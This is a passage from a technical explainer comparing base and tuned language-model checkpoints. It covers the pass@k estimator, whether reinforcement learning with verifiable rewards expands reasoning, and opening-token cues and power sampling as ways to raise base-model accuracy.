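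Tuned models on average matched or beat their base checkpoints on 94 tasks, all yes-or-no questions that condition on two to five characteristics. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. On some tasks, tuning raised the score from zero. Losses on single tasks were less common and occurred mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma pairs. In its summary, the paper cautiously reports that tuning does not substantially change performance.

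How the benchmark sets its zero may explain part of the disagreement. A model scores zero if it does no better than the closer of two uninformed guesses, which are 50% for everyone and a blanket "yes" or "no". Suppose 10% of a group have diabetes. The blanket "no" is off by 10 points, so any estimate above 20% scores zero, including a base checkpoint's hedge of 45%. A tuned model that estimates 5% scores 50 out of 100, and even one that estimates 1% scores 10. Many of the tasks concern uncommon things such as diabetes or cocaine use. Cruz and colleagues found that base checkpoints hedge around 50%, and this scoring rule penalizes hedging far more than overconfidence when the outcome is rare.

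Neither version scored well on these tasks. The best models averaged 17 out of 100 when scored by the probabilities they gave the answer letters, and 33 when asked to pick the probability from a list of ranges. On a subset of the tasks, a rule that gave every subgroup the national average would have scored 46, more than any model tested. The team also fine-tuned two models on 2,500 short invented biographies per dataset, with characteristics drawn in the correct proportions. This brought no consistent improvement, though in principle it should teach the right frequencies.

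### When the probabilities are not available

Comparing probabilities can show whether tuning changed a model's ranking of the options or only its confidence in that ranking. This requires the probabilities from both versions, which many providers withhold. *Epidemiology* could not obtain them for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A tester can instead ask each question many times and count the answers, but *Epidemiology* estimates that this would cost at least a hundred times as much. Even with 100 repetitions, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and an answer with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing.

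Asking the model to state a probability is easier, but in the census study it changed which version looked overconfident. Comparing a tuned model with its base also requires probabilities from both. Cruz and colleagues got GPT-4o mini's probabilities through OpenAI's interface, but the company has not released a base checkpoint to compare them with.

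## Giving the base model many attempts

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach the right answer in too many ways for testers to add up all their probabilities. Testers therefore sample many solutions, count the correct ones and usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure suits base checkpoints because one correct solution is enough, even if a hundred other outputs ramble. Some studies have found that a base checkpoint that does far worse than its tuned version with one attempt overtakes it when both get a few hundred.

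### Estimating pass@k

For $k$ independent attempts, the earlier formula for pass@20 becomes $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt. The tester doesn't know $p$, but can estimate pass@$k$ by making exactly $k$ attempts and recording whether any succeeded. This estimate is unbiased but very noisy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reduced the noise by making 200 attempts per problem for $k$ up to 100.

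Suppose $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to select $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those selections contain only wrong answers. The share of selections with at least one right answer is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. The estimator is unbiased. Any particular selection is a set of $k$ independent attempts, so it contains a success with probability exactly $1-(1-p)^k$, and the average over all selections has the same expected value.

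Chen and colleagues show that substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the first formula gives too low a result on average, because it amounts to drawing the $k$ attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. With one success in four attempts and $k=2$, the unbiased estimate is 0.50 and the substitution gives 0.44.

When $k$ equals $n$, there are no extra attempts to reduce noise, and the unbiased estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Published curves often end at that point, so their right-hand end is the noisiest part.

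### How the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.05. The tuned model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is nine times as likely to be right on a single attempt, but its score can never exceed 0.5, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at the fourteenth attempt, and its score keeps rising towards 1.

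With only one problem, the curves could not cross, because whichever model had the higher $p$ would lead at every $k$. A crossing on a benchmark therefore means that tuning raised the success rate on some problems and lowered it on others. It doesn't show how many problems got worse, or whether anyone would notice in ordinary use. In this example, the tuned model lost a 5% chance of success on one problem and gained 85 percentage points on the other.

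### More supervised fine-tuning, fewer problems within reach

SFT can produce this pattern without reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B to answer MATH problems directly, without written reasoning. They trained it on 12,000 problems and tested it on another 500.

| Epochs of SFT | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
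|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The first column rises with every epoch while the last two fall. If every test problem had the same chance of success, a pass@1 of 4.4% would imply a pass@16 of 51%, and 7.4% would imply 71%. The actual pass@16 figures were 30.0% and 22.9%, so by the fourth epoch the successes were much more concentrated in a few problems.

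Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The usual SFT loss, $-\ln p$ for a reference answer with probability $p$, keeps pushing the model to become more confident in that answer. The model becomes just as confident on test problems, where its most likely answer is often wrong, so further samples mostly repeat the same mistake. To check this, they measured the probability of the model's most likely output on each test problem. This probability rose steadily over training, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. The easiest training problems were the most harmful. Late in the first epoch, further training on them already made pass@256 worse.

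To test the explanation, they changed the loss to $-\ln\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$, which rewards the model for producing the right answer at least once in $N$ attempts. Once $p$ is well above $1/N$, this loss has almost no gradient, so training stops raising the probability of an answer the model already gives often enough. Confidence stayed lower, and pass@k at large $k$ improved, but pass@1 fell. This is good evidence that overconfidence was the cause, because a change meant to limit confidence moved both scores in the predicted directions.

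The effect was much smaller when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Between the third and fifth epochs, pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 9.9% and pass@64 fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, which is within the margin of error. The large fall in the table may therefore be specific to direct answers. The 82.5% is also a doubtful measure of mathematical ability, because a model that writes no working and gets about 4,000 tries at a short answer can get many problems right by guessing many different answers.

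Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar split with written reasoning in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained for ten epochs on rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. On GSM8K, the success rates of individual problems moved towards 0 or 1, and the sampled solutions to a given problem came to use the same sequence of arithmetic steps. The team used the shortcut formula with 100 samples per problem. This shouldn't undermine the result, because the formula mostly underrates models that solve many problems occasionally, as the earlier checkpoints did here.

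They also derived an upper limit on average pass@k. If $\rho$ is the success rate on a single problem, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1-\Big((1-\mathbb{E}[\rho])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

Training can raise the average success rate and still lower this limit if it also makes success rates vary more across problems. At $k=2$ the limit is exact. For the tuned model in the two-problem example, the average is 0.45 and the variance is 0.2025, so the limit is 0.495.

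Averaging the weights of an early SFT checkpoint with those of a late one restored most of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1. Raising the temperature made the late checkpoint's outputs more varied but less accurate. A tuned model with a low pass@k may still have the correct answer among its most probable ones. For Gemma on GSM8K, the best ordinary sampling reached a pass@4 of 0.67, whereas trying the model's four most probable answers once each would have reached 0.83.

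Both studies compare earlier SFT checkpoints with later ones, so they show what too much SFT does, but not whether the first epoch helped or harmed the base checkpoint. The harm may also depend on the data. When Dang and colleagues trained an already tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a broad set of reasoning traces, its pass@k on competition problems still rose, but more slowly.

### RLVR models at small and large k

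In the best-known comparison with the base checkpoint itself, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new ones (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, April 2025). On six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024), they compared base models with RLVR models trained directly from them. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

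The RLVR models led at small $k$ on every benchmark, but the base models passed them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems with a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

A separate experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level math problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

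| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

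The model's first-attempt success rate on the training problems quadrupled, but it solved slightly fewer of them within 256 attempts. On the held-out problems, the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points.

Yue and colleagues also compared which AIME 2024 problems each model solved. The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For two of the problems, the team found that the RLVR model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical outputs. This is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that RLVR mainly made solutions the base model could already produce more common.

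These comparisons avoid one fault of the pass@20 tests by Munjal and colleagues, since the base and RLVR models were sampled at the same temperature (0.6) with the same prompt. The lower diversity of the RLVR model's outputs doesn't fully explain the gap. When the team raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it improved a little but still fell behind. However, the prompt contained no solved examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Some of the RLVR models' lead at $k=1$ must therefore come from answering in the right format, which the base models might also have done if given a few examples.

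The paper's results are less uniform than its claim that base models win "consistently" at large $k$. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, where every score was above 96%. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were ahead, each by less than a point. The loss of coverage is clearest on harder problems and after longer training. The paper's coding and visual tests provide little evidence about base checkpoints, because the models used were already tuned before RLVR.

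Other comparisons give mixed support. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the questions RLVR models gained and lost relative to their starting points, and found some gains but more losses overall. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity after reinforcement learning. When pass@k fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. But they tested only up to ten attempts, too few to see the curves cross even in the two-problem example, and some of their starting models had already learned from another model's reasoning.

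Fine-tuning in general has no such ceiling. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, by SFT on R1's solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base checkpoint's at every $k$ they tried. A base model's pass@256 may therefore be a rough guide to what RLVR alone will achieve, but not to what the model can learn from other fine-tuning.

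### Lucky guesses

The most serious objection to these results is that a wrong argument can end in the right number, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves. On average, it would be credited with about 19 of the 30 problems. Language models don't guess evenly across that range, but the counts of 23 and 19 are weak evidence unless someone checks the reasoning.

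The team checked some of the correct answers by hand. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every solution that ended in the right answer. The base model and the RLVR model each had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of them, and the RLVR model for 23. On AIME 2024, the team first removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had valid solutions for five out of six (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the RLVR model for four out of six. So the base model was not only guessing, although the AIME samples are tiny. The coding results support this too, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck, but the starting models there were not base checkpoints.

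Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but replaces $c$ with the number of attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared the base Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR. They used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each solution several times.

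The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. When an answer counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model could not have memorised those problems, which appeared after its training data ended. The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva. The abstract's statement that RLVR helps "for all values of K" therefore holds for two of the five benchmarks.

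More attempts also make the judge more likely to accept at least one bad solution. If a model reaches the right answer 50 times by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, there is a 39% chance that it will accept at least one of them. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues also reported a strict version in which all of the judge's verdicts had to be favourable, and the RLVR model still scored well. The opposite error is harder to rule out. The judge had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have rejected some valid solutions because the base model skipped steps.

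This result is compatible with the hand checks, because the base model can produce valid solutions to some hard problems even if many of its other successes are accidents. But CoT-Pass@K shows that the crossing on AIME depends on counting those accidents.

Wen and colleagues also explain why RLVR might improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning ends in a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does, $p_c$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of attempts, GRPO's average adjustment is

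$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for correct reasoning,} \qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for incorrect reasoning.}$$

As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more common, but it can only reinforce correct reasoning that occurs in a sample. The argument explains how RLVR can make rare good reasoning common, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but it doesn't show that RLVR creates reasoning the base model never produces. The argument is also consistent with bad reasoning persisting. In the team's own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

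### Longer training and a curriculum

Another objection is that the RLVR runs were too short or too narrow. The usual example is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper whose title says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". As Wen and colleagues describe it, the paper found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR and suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. But it acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Four of its authors later worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which found more losses than gains.

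More training steps alone don't seem to be enough to overtake the base model, since pass@256 fell throughout the 450-step Omni-MATH run. But that run used one subject and a small set of problems, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training could eventually overtake the base model. In the same experiments, sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 made pass@128 somewhat better, though it was still below the base model's.

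Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, changed what the model trains on. Their starting point is the limit noted earlier, that a group of attempts which all fail provides no training signal. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G,$$

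or roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, fewer than one group in a hundred would teach the model anything. The problems it most needs to learn from are almost silent.

Their method, published in June 2026, repeats three steps. The team first makes 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the team fine-tunes on them. Finally, the team runs ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless. Three rounds raised the average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The models trained with this method succeeded in 226 of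 those cases, but failed in 38 where the starting models had succeeded.

This is evidence that training which includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't directly refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that solutions from a stronger model do this. The study didn't include a model that received the worked solutions without the reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much each contributed. Each model received only 60 to 103 solutions over all three rounds, so it is unlikely to have simply copied its new skills from them, but it could still have learned a more effective way of working from them.

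Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time. Sampling the starting models again might have been enough to produce some of the 226 successes.

The starting scores also look too low. At least three of the five "base" models were already tuned. Wen and colleagues used one of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check solutions to competition problems, yet in this paper it scored 0% on AIME 2024 at the first attempt and 15.2% on MATH500. A limit on output length or a failure to extract answers is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability, and training could have raised the score by fixing either problem. Some of the paper's tables are also inconsistent. The curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a pass@1 on MATH500 of 67.0% in one table and 60.4% in another.

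The most relevant result is for Qwen2.5-7B, a true base checkpoint. Its pass@256 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025. It also solved 15 of the 50 problems it had previously failed. This is promising, though nobody checked whether the reasoning behind the new answers was sound.

### Reachable is not the same as reliable

A success at large $k$ shows that the model gives some probability to a correct answer and, if the reasoning is sound, to a correct solution. This is evidence of what the model can do with many tries rather than what it does by default. One example coding problem in Chen and colleagues' 2021 study had a success rate of 0.005. At that rate, the model would need 139 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem and about 600 for a 95% chance.

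Pass@k assumes that a perfect judge picks out the correct attempt, and the same study measured how much this assumption matters. A version of OpenAI's code model Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. When the team generated 100 programs per problem and used the tests to find one that worked, the model solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated sampling came from the tests, which are not part of the model.

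A rare correct solution is valuable for code with good tests, or for proofs that a computer can check, because a program can search the attempts for it. There may be no such check for a medical question or an essay. Majority voting doesn't help much either when the right answer is rare. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

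Reliability matters even more when a task has several steps. If a model succeeds at each of ten independent steps 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time. At 5% per step, with no way to check and retry, it almost never finishes. Raising the success rate from 5% to 90% with RLVR therefore makes a large practical difference, even if the training teaches the model nothing it could not do before. Other methods, such as power sampling and replacing a few tokens, aim for a similar gain without changing the weights.

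## Changing the opening words or the sampling rule

Instead of sampling many responses to a problem, a tester can leave the weights alone and try to improve a single response by changing its first few tokens or the rule for picking tokens. Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the opening of the response and $y$ the rest. Then

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

A base checkpoint can score badly either because it continues badly after any opening words or because it rarely writes the opening words after which it continues well, and its default score doesn't show which.

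### Early evidence

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured where tuned models depart from their base checkpoints. They had a tuned model write a response, then gave the base checkpoint the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, the base checkpoint ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Most of these related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the response went on.

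The team concluded that a good prompt might replace much of the tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three assistant-style sample answers before every question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. Llama 2 70B scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter Llama with URIAL still scored below its own tuned version. As with LIMA, these grades mostly show what a judge liked, and Lin and colleagues say that mathematics and coding may still need tuning. Their token counts also don't show how much a rare change matters, since one early word can change everything that follows.

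Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, changed only that first word. They started a response from each of the ten most probable first tokens and then always took the most probable next token. Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the base version of Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" by default. With two of the other first tokens, it gave the year, 1964, and then the right answer. To choose among the ten responses, they measured the gap in probability between the top two tokens at each position of the final answer. The average gap was 0.12 for the wrong default answer and above 0.94 for both responses that gave the year.

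This method, chain-of-thought decoding, raised PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% on GSM8K, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. A plain request for step-by-step reasoning raised the same base model to 75.1%, so 63.2% wasn't its limit. Wang and Zhou present chain-of-thought decoding as a truer measure of "intrinsic" reasoning because it needs no human prompt. Its gains were smaller on longer artificial puzzles. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible coin flips to track, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is not much better than guessing. Munjal and colleagues later applied the method to base models but not to tuned ones.

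### Two tokens for every problem

Chain-of-thought decoding needs ten responses per question. Wang and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of Olmo 3 7B, instead looked for one opening that would work on every problem. They listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model was most likely to write on 30 training problems from MATH. They then sampled 16 continuations of each opening per problem and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most. The search doesn't use an answer key, but it assumes that right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

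For Olmo 3 7B, the search picked a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, with a different prompt, it picked "Alright,". The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The last column for each model gives results for a version trained from the base checkpoint by reinforcement learning (RL) alone. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

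| Test | Olmo 3 7B, default | Olmo, cue | Olmo, RL | Qwen3-14B, default | Qwen, cue | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

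On MATH-500, a two-token cue with no mathematical content raises Olmo's score as much as RL does, but on AIME, Olmo with the cue still scores well below its RL version. The cue's 25-point lead over RL on GSM8K is doubtful. The RL model should not do worse on grade-school problems than on competition problems, so its low GSM8K score probably reflects a formatting or grading failure.

The default responses show why the cue helps so much. Of 2,000 responses sampled from Olmo 3 7B, 29% began with a paragraph break, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a single line break, and only 24.8% of those were correct. After a single line break, the model often wrote "Answer" and a bare guess, or "Problem" and another statement of the task. The default score of about 42% is therefore an average over several kinds of document, some of which are barely attempts at the problem.

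The exact wording of the cue matters less than one might expect. The paragraph break alone scored 76.6% and "Okay" alone 74.9%. Pairs of random tokens scored between 27% and 42%, so disturbing the default opening isn't enough to reach the higher scores. The cue also lengthened responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but responses with the cue still scored higher when the team cut all responses to the same length. Without the cue, the model needed a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with it.

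Olmo's pass@16 on MATH-500 rose only slightly, from 94.0% to 95.4%. The model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 16 attempts, and the cue made it solve them reliably.

### What reinforcement learning did to the opening

Wang and colleagues trained both base models with RL on MATH for 300 steps to see which half of the split RL changes. The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL models' probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were close after that.

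An experiment tested whether this affects accuracy by having one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other write the rest. The base Olmo model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued the RL model's openings, compared with the RL model's own 75.1%. The RL model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, hardly better than the base model's own 41.7%. In this run, almost all of the RL model's advantage came from its openings.

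Two more experiments support this. Changing a single weight matrix so that the base model wrote the cue by itself gave about the same accuracy as supplying the cue. Running RL with the cue already in place brought little further improvement. These findings concern RL run directly on a base checkpoint. Full post-training improves Olmo much more than the cue does, and the cue is far from a replacement for it. In the same study, the fully post-trained Olmo 3 7B Think scored 96.5% on MATH-500.

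### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether that association causes the word's effect, Wang and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of mid-training on three versions of the data. They left the first unchanged and replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the second. In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short question-answer documents. These are the MATH-500 scores of the retrained models.

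| Mid-training data | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" renamed "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Renamed, and "Question:" changed to "Okay," | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

When asked to factor an expression in a response that opened with "Chicken", the model trained on unchanged data made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. After training on the full 100 billion tokens of renamed data, the model scored 76.9% with the opening "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay".

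"Okay" still helped after the renaming because it had already helped before mid-training. However, its probability after a paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. The model almost never wrote the word but still reasoned well when a tester supplied it. This is the clearest case of a difference between how likely the model is to write an opening word and how well it reasons after it. In the third version, where "Okay" had come to introduce short questions, supplying it sharply lowered the score.

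The team did the same with an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then raised accuracy about as much as "Think step by step" (17% against 15%). They also reproduced the "chicken" result in SmolLM3.

A cue therefore works by getting the model to continue a kind of document it has learned to continue. For Olmo, those documents include the mid-training traces, so the score with a cue is good evidence of what the finished checkpoint can do, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do it from ordinary web text.

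### Where the cues fail

None of the openings the team tried helped Llama 3.1 8B. Its best score on MATH-500 without worked examples was 2%, and when the prompt included four examples, every opening lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions by default, gained 2 or 3 points. Qwen3-14B became slightly worse at programming when given its opening for mathematics.

The Olmo cue still helped when the prompt included worked examples. With four solved problems in the prompt, Olmo 3 7B scored 38.8% without the cue and 67.5% with it. A tester who followed the usual advice to give base models examples, but left out the cue, would have underrated this model by almost 30 points.

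Small changes to a cue can also reverse its effect on other behaviour. On unsafe requests, the base Olmo model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time after a paragraph break and "Okay", but 42.4% of the time after "Okay," on the same line.

### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes the sampling rule for the whole response, whereas a fixed cue changes only one moment in it. Karan and Du reason that if RL mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, one could sharpen it directly by drawing each complete response with probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the response's probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. They use $\alpha = 4$.

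Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "First" 40% of the time, always followed by the same solution, and with "Let" 60% of the time, followed by one of three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. Sharpening only the first token with $\alpha = 4$ gives "First" a weight of $0.4^4$ and "Let" a weight of $0.6^4$, so the model starts with "First" 16% of the time. Sharpening whole responses gives "Let" a weight of $3 \times 0.2^4$ instead, and "First" rises to 84%. Power sampling favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution over an opening that leads to many less likely ones.

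Nobody can add up $p^\alpha$ over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
3. The program keeps the new version $z'$ in place of the old version $z$ with probability

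$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(z')^{\alpha}\, q(z \mid z')}{p(z)^{\alpha}\, q(z' \mid z)}\right\},$$

where $q(z' \mid z)$ is the chance of proposing $z'$ from $z$.

4. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

With $N$ rewrites per block, blocks of $B$ tokens and a response of $T$ tokens, this method generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For their average response of 679 tokens, the factor is 8.84. It is proportional to response length, so with the same settings it would be about 88 for a response ten times as long.

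The table shows percent accuracy for the two base models. Their GRPO versions were trained on MATH, so that training did not include programming.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
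| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming, but most of the gain over ordinary sampling comes from the lower temperature, which takes no extra computation. The starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also about as low as the disputed baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. Power sampling adds about 25 points to that score, but only about 10 to the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Under ordinary sampling, the two models have identical scores on HumanEval and also on a third test, made up of science questions, which may be a copying mistake. The largest gain the paper reports, 51.9 points on HumanEval, is for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a tuned model.

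Power sampling has helped less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on three other models. It beat ordinary sampling by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME, where the share of Qwen3-4B responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. They allowed 8,192 tokens per response, so a longer limit or a better sampler might improve the results. Power sampling also depends on the assumption that likely text is correct, which Chan and colleagues question and which may hold less often on hard problems.

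Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) starts its rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates computation at such points.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

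RL may change particular choices rather than sharpen the base model everywhere. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL. On AIME 2024 responses, the probabilities were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions after one RL method and more than 98% after another. SFT changed far more positions. The team then swapped tokens between the models during generation. A small share of RL tokens raised the base model to RL accuracy, and a similarly small share of base tokens lowered the RL model to base accuracy. Rare changes can therefore account for the whole gain, which is a reason not to treat the URIAL token counts as proof that tuning does little.

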